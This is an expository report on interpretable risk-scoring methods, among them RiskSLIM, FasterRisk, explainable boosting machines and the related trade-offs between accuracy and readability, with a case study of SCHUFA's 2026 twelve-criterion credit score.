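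The program uses the past cases only to compute the planes, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of cases. Additional features are much harder to handle. Within 20 minutes, RiskSLIM proved that it had found the best score on the breast cancer and mushroom data. On the other four datasets, it stopped with gaps of 3.5 to 27.8 percent.

The proof helped in a project with Massachusetts General Hospital, where doctors wanted to predict which intensive-care patients would have a seizure in the next 24 hours. The data had 5,427 recordings of brain activity and 87 variables. The doctors wanted at most four features and added rules about which ones could appear together and which could only raise the predicted risk.

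A penalised regression without any of these restrictions used 29 features and had an AUC of 0.844. RiskSLIM's four-feature score had an AUC of 0.801, with a proof that no score obeying the same rules had a lower loss on the data. Together, the restrictions therefore lowered the AUC by about 0.04. The best rounded score that obeyed the rules had an AUC of only 0.745, so a developer who had tried only rounding would have blamed the doctors' rules for a drop that was mostly due to rounding.

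A penalised regression with at most four features reached only 0.742, even though it used decimal weights and did not have to meet most of the doctors' other rules. The poor results of the rounding methods on these data therefore came mostly from the penalty, which was applied before any rounding.

A fifth feature would have raised RiskSLIM's AUC from 0.801 to 0.816. The doctors turned it down because it might have made the score slower to calculate at the bedside.

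### Faster searches without the proof

RiskSLIM struggles when features are numerous and overlap. With a limit of 15 minutes, it could not finish a score of more than two features on Florida arrest data with 134 features, or of more than one feature on credit data with 1,917. FasterRisk gives up the proof of optimality and takes less than five minutes on all nine datasets in its paper, the largest of which has 2,024 features. It has three stages:

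1. **Beam search.** The program finds the ten best single features, tries adding every other feature to each of them, and keeps the ten best pairs. It continues in this way up to *k* features. For 5 features out of 500, this takes about 20,000 trial additions instead of 255 billion sets. The search can miss a set whose members are useless until all of them are present.
2. **A pool.** It removes one feature from the best set, puts another in its place, and keeps the new set if the loss rises by no more than 30 percent. Repeating this produces up to about 50 alternatives.
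3. **Rounding with multipliers.** It tries 20 multipliers for each set. For each multiplier, it rounds the weights one at a time, up or down, choosing whichever step does the least estimated harm to the loss.

FasterRisk generally had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM, with the largest differences on the credit and arrest data. Even after running for four days, RiskSLIM still had a higher loss than FasterRisk on most datasets, because it has no multipliers and so has fewer scores to choose from.

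The difference between a limit on features and a limit on inputs matters to an auditor, because one input can supply several features. The 134 features in the Florida data come from seven fields, since the researchers turned each number into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is 23 or younger. FasterRisk's seven-feature score for these data has three features based on the number of prior offences and four based on age, so it uses only two inputs. A missing value can also change the total. In the seven-feature credit score, a missing value for the time since the last credit inquiry lowers the total by 2 points compared with an inquiry from a few months ago.

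In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) extended FasterRisk so that the user can limit the number of variables as well as the number of questions. The extension, GroupFasterRisk, can also prevent the score from falling as a variable such as bilirubin rises. The researchers built scores from 49 variables using data on 30,238 intensive-care patients, then tested the scores on patients from other hospitals. The table compares these scores with three that hospitals already use.

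| Score | Variables | AUC, original data | AUC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | not computable | 0.873 |

Accuracy on the original data levelled off after about 30 variables. Going from 10 to 40 variables raised the AUC by 0.045 on that data but by only 0.020 at the other hospitals, perhaps because some of the extra variables reflect local practices where the data was collected. APACHE IVa is slightly more accurate still, but it needs 142 variables, and the researchers could not compute it on the original data because the admission diagnoses were missing.

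Another approach is to build up the points gradually instead of searching for them. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) uses boosted trees that each test only one condition, such as whether the patient is 70 or older. Because each variable has only a few permitted cut-offs, the same condition recurs in many trees, and the program adds their values together. If "70 or older" appears 40 times at 0.02 each, the final table has one entry of 0.8. The result is an additive model with steps instead of curves.

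AutoScore is a program that cuts variables into bands, fits a regression and turns the weights into points. On four datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the boosted scores had 17 rules on average and AutoScore's had 41, and the boosted scores had a higher AUC on all four. Their AUC was between 0.003 and 0.025 lower than XGBoost's. The largest gap was on home-equity credit, where the boosted scores reached 0.776, XGBoost reached 0.801, and ordinary logistic regression reached 0.789.

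This method doesn't solve the problem at the start of this section, because the points are decimals and there is no limit on the number of features. Having fewer rules means having fewer cut-offs, but not necessarily fewer inputs. The score can also jump sharply at a cut-off. Georgantas and Richiardi point out that their heart-failure score, read literally, gives a 70-year-old twice the risk of a 69-year-old.

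### Why a short score is often among the best

Such severe restrictions often reduce accuracy only slightly. One explanation is that the more models perform almost as well as the best one, the more likely it is that at least one of them is simple. The literature calls these near-equal models the Rashomon set. If the best model has an error rate of *L*, the set contains every model with an error rate of at most *L* + θ, where θ is a tolerance such as one percentage point.

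Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that random outcomes tend to make this set large. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events that no file contains yet, such as losing a job next spring. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes the measured error of any model more variable. Suppose that a model is wrong about 10 percent of people, and chance then flips 20 percent of all outcomes. Its error rate becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 percent, and the variance of its errors rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
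2. Because of this, performance on past cases becomes a poorer guide to performance on new ones. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the measured error rate rises from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.
3. The developer notices in cross-validation that complicated models do worse on new cases than on old ones, and switches to a simpler type of model.
4. Among simpler models, a larger fraction are near-equal to the best of their type. With so many good ones, an even simpler one may be among them.

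By the same arithmetic, the first step also narrows the gap between two models' error rates. If chance flips a share ρ of the outcomes, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. At 20 percent noise, a complicated model's 2-point advantage falls to 1.2 points, while the uncertainty about both error rates grows.

Semenova and colleagues prove the first step for several kinds of noise. They demonstrate the fourth on 19 datasets and prove it for decision trees under certain assumptions. The third step assumes a sensible developer, so it does not hold for one who never checks for overfitting. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that the argument applies even if a complicated process produced the data, because noise would still force the developer to simplify.

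The theory makes a good short score more likely but does not guarantee one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states two conditions: there must be enough noise, and simple models must be able to approximate complicated ones well enough. The second condition fails when features matter only in combination. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent, each is "yes" half the time, and the risk is 10 percent when their values match and 40 percent when they differ. Neither feature alone helps the lender predict risk, because the average risk is 25 percent whatever its value. Every point score built on the two features has an AUC of 0.5, while a tree that splits on both reaches 0.70.

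Large samples also weaken the argument. With millions of records, a developer can measure small differences reliably, so the random variation in the second step no longer rules out a complicated model. Medicare has samples this large, and many weak diagnosis signals considerably improved the ranking of patients there.

The theory also doesn't quite match its use here, because Semenova and colleagues count wrong yes-or-no predictions, whereas a risk score has to rank people and estimate probabilities. Two models can make the same number of wrong predictions and still differ in AUC, as in the probation data in the previous section.

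### Which short list?

Having many near-equal models makes it harder to explain why a score uses the inputs it does. The FasterRisk paper lists the twelve best five-feature scores from its pool for the sales-call data. Their losses differ by less than 0.3 percent, and their test AUCs range from 0.765 to 0.772. Some use the consumer price index, others use a measure of employment, and one subtracts points if the bank called on a landline.

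The last two scores on the list differ in only one line, which gives a point for being retired in the first and for being 60 or older in the second. Their AUCs are 0.766 and 0.767. For a 62-year-old who still works and has no other points, the first gives a 35 percent chance of opening an account and the second gives 42 percent. Most of the other ten scores use neither feature and are about as accurate. So whether this bank's score "uses age" depends on which of twelve almost equally good formulas someone picked.

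The choice of features can also change with the data. In *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach* (2017), Mullainathan and Spiess split an American housing survey into ten parts and fitted a lasso to each part to predict house values. The selected variables changed from part to part, while the accuracy stayed about the same, because the features overlap. Larger houses have more bedrooms and more bathrooms, so either count can substitute for the other, and small chance differences between samples determine which one the lasso gives weight to.

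Anyone can still read the five features off whichever formula the bank picks, but the list is weak evidence about what drives the outcome, and features missing from it may also predict that outcome. An auditor has to check the list again after each refit, even if the reported accuracy has not changed.

The same abundance lets an auditor test a lender's claim that it needs a contested input, such as age, for accuracy. The auditor can ask the lender to forbid that input and run the search again. If FasterRisk finds a score without age that does as well on new cases, the claim is wrong. If it finds none, the search may have missed one. RiskSLIM can settle that question for scores of the same form when it closes its optimality gap, by proving how much the loss on the lender's data must rise without age.

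## How readable is an additive score as features multiply?

A five-feature score is readable mainly because it is short. Additive models can use many more features and still give each one its own chart. With 500 features, though, few people will read every chart, and overlap between features can make each chart misleading.

The general form of the model is

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

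For a loan score, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the chance of default and $g$ converts it to log-odds. The constant $b$ corresponds to the "minus 3" in the toy loan score. Each $f_i$ is one feature's shape function. Each $f_{ij}$ depends on two features, so it is drawn as a heat map instead of a curve. One such term might make a missed payment count more on a new account than on an old one. Developers usually include only some of the possible pairs.

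### How an explainable boosting machine fits its curves

Backfitting, an older method, refits one feature's curve at a time. It holds the other curves fixed, fits the new one to whatever they leave unexplained, and repeats this for each feature until the curves barely change. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) instead builds all its curves gradually from small decision trees.

1. The program starts by giving everyone a risk of 15 percent, or log-odds of −1.73.
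2. It looks only at missed payments. Borrowers with a recent one defaulted 35 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, so the first guess was too low for one group and too high for the other. A small tree corrects a tiny part of the error, perhaps adding 0.02 to the first group's log-odds and subtracting 0.005 from the second's.
3. It moves on to account age and fits another small tree to the errors that remain, then does the same for recent applications.
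4. After the last feature it returns to the first, and it may repeat the cycle thousands of times.

Each tree tests only one feature, unlike those in an ordinary boosted-tree model, so all the trees for account age add up to a single curve with many small steps. Each tree also makes only a tiny correction, which keeps the model from assigning a shared effect entirely to the first feature in the training cycle.

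*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes FAST, the usual procedure for adding pairs of features. It fits the single-feature curves first, then adds pairs one by one, choosing those that most reduce the remaining error.

### Counting the charts

A model with *d* features has *d*(*d* − 1)/2 possible pairs. The table also shows what a reader has to review if the developer keeps five pairs per feature, the default that Koike (2026) reports in *BAM* for the EBM software.

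| Features | Possible pairs | Curves and heat maps at five pairs per feature | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 72 | 1.2 hours |
| 50 | 1,225 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 500 | 124,750 | 3,000 | 50 hours |

Other settings produce fewer charts. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) fitted EBMs to 24 public datasets. Each model kept about 15 pairs, roughly one per feature.

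None of this makes it much harder to find out whether the score uses a given feature. If the model has no pairs, it uses a feature exactly when that feature's curve is not flat, and a few lines of code can check 500 curves for flatness. If it has pairs, a feature that appears in no curve or heat map is unused, and one that appears is almost certainly used, although a curve and a heat map could in theory cancel out.

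A feature's effect is much harder to see once the feature belongs to several pairs. For one of the 24 datasets, which records hourly bicycle rentals, an EBM with pairs described the effect of the hour with one curve and seven heat maps. Moving the time from 8 to 10 a.m. on a working day usually lowered the prediction by between 257 and 430 rentals, depending on the other features. The effect of the hour may really depend on the weather, so this spread is not a mistake, but it can't be read from a single chart.

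The researchers also asked whether the predicted rentals fell in every hour from 6 to 11 p.m. They had to run the model on all 17,379 rows of data to find out that this happened on 97 percent of working days and 78 percent of days off. An auditor who wants to know whether an extra missed payment ever lowers a borrower's predicted risk would also have to run the model on the data, and an additive model that has to be checked this way has lost much of its advantage over boosted trees.

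### Effects that move between curves

The curves have another weakness, even without pairs. Suppose a lender's model includes the number of late payments in the past year and the number in the past two years. For most borrowers the two counts are equal. The table shows three models whose curves are all straight lines.

| Log-odds per late payment in the past year | Log-odds per late payment in the past two years | Total for two late payments last month | Total for two late payments 18 months ago |
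|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

All three models give the same score to anyone whose counts match, so their overall accuracy is nearly the same. But their charts differ greatly. The first suggests that only recent lateness matters, and the third suggests that older late payments make a borrower safer.

Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It arises when some function of one feature, $h_i(x_i)$, is close to a sum of functions of the others, $\sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j)$. The model can then add any multiple Δ of $h_i$ to one curve and take it back from the rest:

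$$\sum_j f_j(x_j) \approx \big[f_i(x_i) + \Delta h_i(x_i)\big] + \sum_{j \neq i}\big[f_j(x_j) - \Delta h_j(x_j)\big]$$

In the example, both functions are the counts. Setting Δ = −0.3 turns the first model into the second, and Δ = 0.3 turns it into the third.

Each chart still describes its own model exactly. The third model does lower the predicted risk of a borrower whose late payments are 18 months old, and an auditor can see this on the chart and would have good reason to raise it with the lender. But the curve is poor evidence about borrowers, because the data contain few people whose counts differ, and so the three models fit the data almost equally well. Those few people are the ones whose scores depend on which model the lender happened to get.

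Zhang and colleagues give an example with artificial data, where the right answer is known. The outcome depended directly on three of seven features. An additive model with those three had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing one of the three with another feature that had helped to generate it raised the error only to 0.539. Random noise alone would produce an error of about 0.5, so the wrong list of features predicted the outcome almost as well as the right one.

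The problem tends to get worse as features multiply, because more combinations of features can imitate one another. It can also hide effects. Van Ness and Udell (2024) point out in *Interpretable Prediction and Feature Selection for Survival Analysis* that correlated features dampen each other's charts, so each seems less important than it is. If a lender used ten overlapping counts of late payments, a total effect of 0.6 might be split into ten effects of 0.06. A rejected applicant could then conclude from the charts that late payments hardly mattered.

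Some programs penalise models whose curves are correlated. When two features are identical, such a program arbitrarily keeps one and drops the other. Zhang and colleagues think the best available compromise is to show experts several models that perform almost equally well, instead of one. This would at least show an auditor which curves are stable across them.

### How much accuracy additive models give up

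*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number, and 79 classification datasets, where it is yes or no. In regression, the EBM had the best average rank. The next group included symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, and another type of additive model. Ordinary linear models were in the bottom group.

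The EBM did worse on datasets with many features and on those with few cases per feature, which Billa and colleagues call sparse. Linear models were less affected, presumably because a straight line takes less data to estimate than a curve, but this doesn't show that they outperform the EBM when there are many features. The datasets may also differ in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than adding features to a single dataset would.

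The results were much less clear for yes-or-no outcomes, which are what most risk scores predict. The EBM had a slight advantage and a simple method called naive Bayes did badly, but the ranking of the other methods was inconsistent. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which method would do better from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how much the two classes overlapped, but mostly failed. A lender therefore has little choice but to try several readable models on its own data.

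The EBM's lead may also come partly from its use of feature pairs. An earlier study found that the rival additive model could beat the EBM, and Billa and colleagues attribute the difference to that study not allowing the EBM to use any pairs. The more accurate version of the EBM is therefore also harder to read.

All 16 methods in the comparison were readable, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring readability. Billa and colleagues cite work by Kruschel and colleagues on additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Recent results from TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, are less encouraging.

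TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91 percent of datasets (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The table shows part of the November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026). The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average, than the listed method's.

| Method | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Gap to the best method, classification |
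|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1,070 | 435 | 32% |
| EBM | 1,302 | 1,150 | 22% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 1,515 | 19% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,920 | 2,395 | 6% |

The first three entries each combine several tuned versions of the method. An auditor would want to read a single tuned EBM, which scored 1,268 in classification.

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 66 percent of classification datasets and 89 percent of regression datasets, but its margin on classification is usually small. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record accuracy, counts 30 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes among TabArena's 38 classification datasets. TabArena scores those 30 by AUC. On a dataset where the EBM had an AUC of 0.80, the average gaps in the table would correspond to roughly 0.77 for the linear model, 0.81 for LightGBM and 0.83 for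 Kumo-Tabular.

The last of these is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network already trained on many other tables, often artificial ones. It takes the developer's past cases as input and predicts new ones without further training. Most studies in this report compare readable models only with boosted trees, so they now understate what an unreadable model can achieve.

The gap also varies a lot between problems. In the bicycle study, XGBoost clearly beat an EBM without pairs on 12 of the 14 regression datasets, but on only 5 of the 10 classification datasets. On small regression datasets, with fewer than ten features, an EBM can outperform XGBoost. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) ranked six models on such data in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*. An EBM with four interaction terms had an average rank of 2.3, compared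 with 3.3 for XGBoost and 1.6 for a foundation model.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a large gap between logistic regression (AUC 0.734) and a neural network (AUC 0.792) on 20,000 loan applications to a lender in southern Europe. An additive model such as an EBM might have closed part of the gap, because it can fit a curve to each feature where logistic regression fits a straight line.

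### Keeping an additive model small

The most direct remedy for too many charts is to use fewer features. Van Ness and Udell's program, DyS, drops features while it fits the curves. It multiplies each curve by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that can reach exactly 0. Training penalizes gates above 0, so a feature tends to stay only if it reduces the prediction error enough to outweigh the penalty.

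DyS was tested on hospital records from about 670,000 patients, with 2,410 features, to predict when a patient would develop heart failure. It kept between 45 and 65 features and had an average AUC of 0.826. The best of four neural networks, using every feature, had 0.829. Limited to ten features, DyS had an AUC of 0.799. The comparison is not very demanding, since another of the four networks scored 0.536, barely better than guessing, and it included no boosted trees. Even so, dropping about 98 percent of the features seems to have lowered the AUC very little.

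DyS also considers pairs only among the features that survive. With 50 survivors, there are 1,225 possible pairs, compared with 2.9 million among the full 2,410 features. Like FasterRisk's beam search, DyS can miss features that matter only in combination.

Even fifty features may be hard to interpret. The ten most important in the published chart came from only six facts about the patient. Three were measures of body temperature (its average, its minimum and how much it varied), and blood pressure and gender supplied two each. The curve for average temperature sloped upward for heart failure at one year and downward at three years. Van Ness and Udell suggest a medical explanation, that a high temperature goes with immediate risk and a low one with some longer-term condition. Another possibility is that part of the effect moved from one temperature curve to another. Readers can't distinguish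 these explanations from the average temperature curve alone.

A second approach is to choose the pairs better, so that fewer are needed. Jia and colleagues use a foundation model to do this. Their program, TabDistill, hides different sets of features from the model and looks for combinations whose joint effect on the prediction differs from the sum of their separate effects. The combinations it finds most often become terms in an EBM. Using an unreadable foundation model does not make the final score unreadable, because the model is used only to help choose which terms to include.

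One study compared nine ways of choosing the interaction terms in an explainable boosting machine (EBM) on 79 small datasets. With only one interaction term allowed, TabDistill had an average AUC rank of 2.8 (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the standard FAST procedure. With six terms, FAST was slightly ahead, at 3.7 against 4.0. So TabDistill helps most when the developer wants very few terms, which is also when the model is easiest to read.

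However, TabDistill can pick combinations of three features, which don't fit on an ordinary heat map. In data on used Fiat 500s, for example, it found that the effect of longitude and latitude on price depended on whether the car was a sport model. Also, every dataset tested had fewer than ten features, so there were at most 36 pairs to choose from. The results therefore don't show whether it would find the right few among the 124,750 pairs that 500 features produce.

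Koike argues that an EBM's heat maps, however few there are, have such irregular contours and sudden local jumps that a practitioner can't check them against what is known about the subject. His alternative, BAM, restricts each pair of features to a single smooth hill or valley with a centre, a height, a tilt and a width in each direction. A model of survival on the Titanic used three of these shapes. The first raised the estimated chance of survival for women in first class, which a reader can easily compare with the historical record.

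With 15 shapes, BAM can use at most 30 features, however many the developer starts with. The table compares BAM's accuracy with that of other models on two datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and on the bicycle data, where a lower error is better.

| Model | Income over a threshold (AUC) | Diabetes (AUC) | Bicycle rentals (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.825 | 141.9 |
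| BAM, 15 shapes | 0.912 | 0.824 | 66.0 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.928 | 0.829 | 99.8 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.929 | 0.831 | 49.4 |
| XGBoost | 0.928 | 0.823 | 40.6 |

BAM did much better than single-feature curves at predicting bicycle rentals, which depend heavily on combinations such as the hour and the type of day. For diabetes, it did no better than logistic regression, an even simpler model. The EBM without pairs did as well as or better than XGBoost on both yes-or-no outcomes, so a developer who got similar results would not need any heat maps.

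Koike's complaint about standard heat maps is plausible, but it rests on his own reading of the charts. He did not test whether other people understand BAM's hills and valleys better than heat maps.

### How well people read the charts

The bicycle study included a test with people. Its proposed model, CALM, draws several curves for the same feature instead of heat maps. For example, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. Across the 24 datasets, CALM added about eight curves to a plain additive model. Where XGBoost was more accurate than the plain model, CALM typically closed about a third of the accuracy gap, though an EBM with pairs often did better.

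Twenty-five people, ranging from novices to experts in machine learning, answered questions about how the predicted number of rentals changes with the hour. They used CALM's curves for one set of questions and an EBM-style curve with heat maps for another. They answered 54 percent correctly with CALM's curves and 34 percent with the heat maps. The gap was wider among the 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert, who got 65 percent right with CALM's curves and 31 percent with the heat maps.

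The study was small, and its designers were testing their own model. They also did not vary the order of the formats or the data shown in each, so practice or easier questions may explain part of the difference. The low scores are perhaps more informative than the difference. Participants got nearly half the questions wrong even with the easier charts, although the questions concerned a single feature, the time of day, in a model of bicycle rentals, a subject that needs no special knowledge. An auditor of a credit score would have to answer such questions about dozens of features, many of them less familiar.

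### Checking one person's file

A person who receives a score may only want to know whether the lender or court has the right facts about them, and have no interest in the curves in general. Checking those facts takes more work as the number of fields grows, even if the model is perfectly clear.

If each field has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that a file with *n* fields contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

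| Fields | 6 | 12 | 26 | 137 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one error | 6% | 11% | 23% | 75% |

Real errors are probably not independent. If a clerk attaches another person's criminal record to a file, many fields go wrong together. For the same average error rate, fewer files then contain errors, but the affected files contain more of them.

In the table, 137 is the number of items in the COMPAS questionnaire, and 26 is the most that its violence score uses. Errors in the other items don't affect the score. But a defendant who doesn't know which items the score uses has to check all 137. With a reliable list of the 26, the defendant could skip about four-fifths of the items.

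An additive model makes it easy to calculate how much correcting an input would change the score. If a lender has recorded a two-year-old account as brand new, the contribution on the account-age curve described at the start of the report should be 0.6 instead of 1.4, so the correction lowers the log-odds by 0.8 for any applicant. A stated risk of 27 percent would fall to 14 percent. If account age also appears in five pairs, the applicant has to read five heat maps as well, which requires the correct values of five other features.

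One wrong fact can also enter the score more than once. An account's opening date might affect the age of the newest account, the age of the oldest and the average account age. The applicant would have to recalculate all three and look up each on its own curve. To do this, the applicant also needs to know which raw fields each feature comes from, and the published curves don't show that.

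## What happened when SCHUFA cut its credit score from 250 criteria to 12?

In March 2026 Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, set out to let people check their own scores in this way. Banks, phone companies and online shops ask SCHUFA for a score before they agree to a contract, and it holds data on about 68 million people. The new score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA says people can calculate it from their own data "without any statistical expertise".

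SCHUFA's old score probably used fewer than the roughly 250 criteria often reported, including in Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. According to BIIA, an association of business information companies, SCHUFA chose the twelve from 250 possible criteria, so 250 seems to be the number of candidates. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in 2022 that the score for banks used 17 parameters, so for a bank customer the list may have shrunk only from 17 to 12.

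The number of scores fell much further. heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, an article from the development period, counts more than 50, including six for different industries and others built for single customers. Their criteria also interacted. When someone applied for a credit card at a new bank, six factors mattered, including the number of cards, the age of the oldest one and the number of current accounts. SCHUFA had an online simulator, but could tell people only that the effect of a new contract depended on the individual case. For the new score, it removed as many interactions as it could and favoured criteria whose effect runs in one direction, so that each extra loan in the past year means a higher risk.

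### Adding up one person's points

Take a woman who moved eight months ago. She has had a current account with an overdraft for ten years, and has never had a credit card, a loan or a mortgage. In the past year she asked one bank about a credit card but didn't take one, and two online shops checked her credit, a few months apart.

The criteria come from SCHUFA's list. The ranges for credit lines, recent loans and remaining loan terms come from Expatica, a website for people living abroad, and the other ranges come from SCHUFA's pages on each criterion.

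| Criterion | Possible points | Her situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | none | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 10 years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | no card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 8 months | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | none | 36 |
| Account and card inquiries or openings, past 12 months | 0–117 | one | 82 |
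| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | none | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | no loan | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | never had one | 9 |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | none | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **706** |

Her 706 points put her in the "acceptable" class, which runs from 642 to 708. "Good" starts at 709 and "excellent" at 776. If just one shop had checked her credit, she would have 99 points for that criterion instead of 71, and her total of 734 would put her in the "good" class. SCHUFA says each company decides whether to run such a check.

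The model is additive, with points assigned in steps and no interactions between features, so moving house lowers the score by the same number of points whatever else is in the file. The two middle classes are only 67 points wide, so one step can change a person's class. SCHUFA gives the full 94 points to people who have lived at the same address for 20 years, and none for the first seven months at a new one. Someone with 790 points who moves after 20 years, without having missed a payment, drops to 696, from excellent to acceptable.

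According to SCHUFA, having no credit card earns 24 points, while a new card earns none for six months, then 14 points, and 23 after a year. A first card therefore has to be more than a year old before it earns more points than having none. Applying for it also lowers the points for inquiries by 35, from 117 to 82, if there were no others in the past year. SCHUFA counts all account and card inquiries within 28 days as one, so asking several banks in that period lowers the score no more than asking one.

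A single fact can also count under several criteria. If the woman in the example took out a seven-year instalment loan, she would lose all 61 points under the remaining-term criterion. She would also lose the 9 points that SCHUFA gives people without an instalment loan, and some of the 66 points for taking out no loans in the past year.

The published points make some of SCHUFA's claims easy to check. SCHUFA says inquiries now account for around 20 percent of the score, down from 40 percent in the old bank score. The two inquiry criteria account for 216 of 999 points, or 22 percent, so the 20 percent figure is about right. The 40 percent figure is harder to confirm because SCHUFA showed its full algorithm only under a confidentiality agreement.

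If a person has an unpaid default, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the company only that a default exists. Once the person has paid, the first line gives 100 points, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA says that an inquiry from a debt collector also lowers the score for 12 months, but its explanation of the points doesn't give the size of the deduction, so someone with such an inquiry on file could not reproduce the total from the public description alone.

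### Accuracy compared with what?

SCHUFA was fairly candid about accuracy before the launch. The old industry scores dated from 2016 and relied on data from 2014. Andre Muhle, who heads the department for decision strategies, told reporters that newer data alone would have made the score significantly better at separating good risks from bad ones. The newer data reflected the growth of comparison websites, small short-term loans and online shopping. SCHUFA then dropped variables that it found hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, and this removed some of that improvement. Muhle expected the final score to be about as accurate as the old ones.

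Even so, SCHUFA may have given up some accuracy to make the score readable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old score had an AUC of 0.80 and that a complicated score fitted to the new data would have reached 0.82. A twelve-criterion score with an AUC of 0.80 would match the old one but fall 0.02 short of what SCHUFA could have built. Muhle's remarks imply that there was such a shortfall, but not how large it was.

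After the launch, according to Huertas, SCHUFA said that tests by its corporate customers had confirmed the new score's accuracy. Those customers can judge this well because they know which of their own borrowers paid. SCHUFA also says that independent experts have confirmed how well its methods separate good risks from bad, though this statement covers its scoring methods in general. Neither statement includes an AUC or any other figure. The claim that the new score is accurate is plausible because features from a single credit file overlap heavily, but outsiders still have to rely on SCHUFA's word.

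According to SCHUFA figures reported by Huertas, 83 percent of consumers stay in the same class, 9 percent move up and 8 percent move down, most commonly from excellent to good. If those shares hold for all 68 million people on file, more than five million moved down. Even if the two scores are equally accurate overall, they put roughly one person in six in different classes, and the figures don't show which class is right for those people.

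### The score a lender actually uses

A consumer who recalculates the new score may be checking a number that the lender never saw, because most companies have not yet switched to it. SCHUFA says that around 25 percent of the companies that used its industry scores have switched, including eight of its 100 largest customers. Huertas gives the same figure for March 2026. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to be using the new score by the end of the year. Large customers presumably run most of the credit checks, so the new score was probably used in less than a quarter of checks in the spring.

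Banks have reason to switch slowly, because they generally must notify their supervisor and get its approval before changing scores. SCHUFA will keep the old industry scores available until the end of 2028. The plan for a single score did not cover models built for individual customers, so some lenders may keep using a different formula after 2028.

The old and new scores can differ in their inputs as well as their weights. SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name are not criteria in the new score, according to the German consumer finance publication Biallo (2026). But SCHUFA lists date of birth among the data that can go into its older scores. An applicant could correctly conclude from the twelve criteria that age is not one of them, and still be turned down because of an older score that uses it.

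The new score may also differ in method from SCHUFA's other scores. During development, SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said the new score would stay with logistic regression and avoid artificial intelligence, because complex models would be harder to explain. SCHUFA's description of its current methods lists both logistic regression and gradient tree boosting. If Birkholz's plan held, SCHUFA uses gradient tree boosting for other scores, but it doesn't specify which.

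Before the reform, SCHUFA showed every consumer a "basic score", a weighted average that Birkholz said played no real role in decisions. The SAFE Finance Blog describes a confusing case from Austria, where a phone company refused to extend a woman's contract, saying her credit score was too low for €10 a month. When she asked the credit bureau for her score, it sent her one that showed excellent creditworthiness.

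### Checking the sum and accepting the criteria

Complaints began soon after the launch. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (vzbv, 2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, analyses cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May. The centres pass on especially striking cases, which vzbv warns cannot show how common a problem is among the centres' clients or in the population. Most people may not have checked their score at all. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a survey from around the time of the launch in which a majority of Germans had never looked theirs up.

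Many of the people in vzbv's report could not understand why their rating had fallen when neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One man said that his rating rose under the old system and fell sharply a day later under the new one. People can use the published points to understand their new total, but they would also need the old formula to understand the drop.

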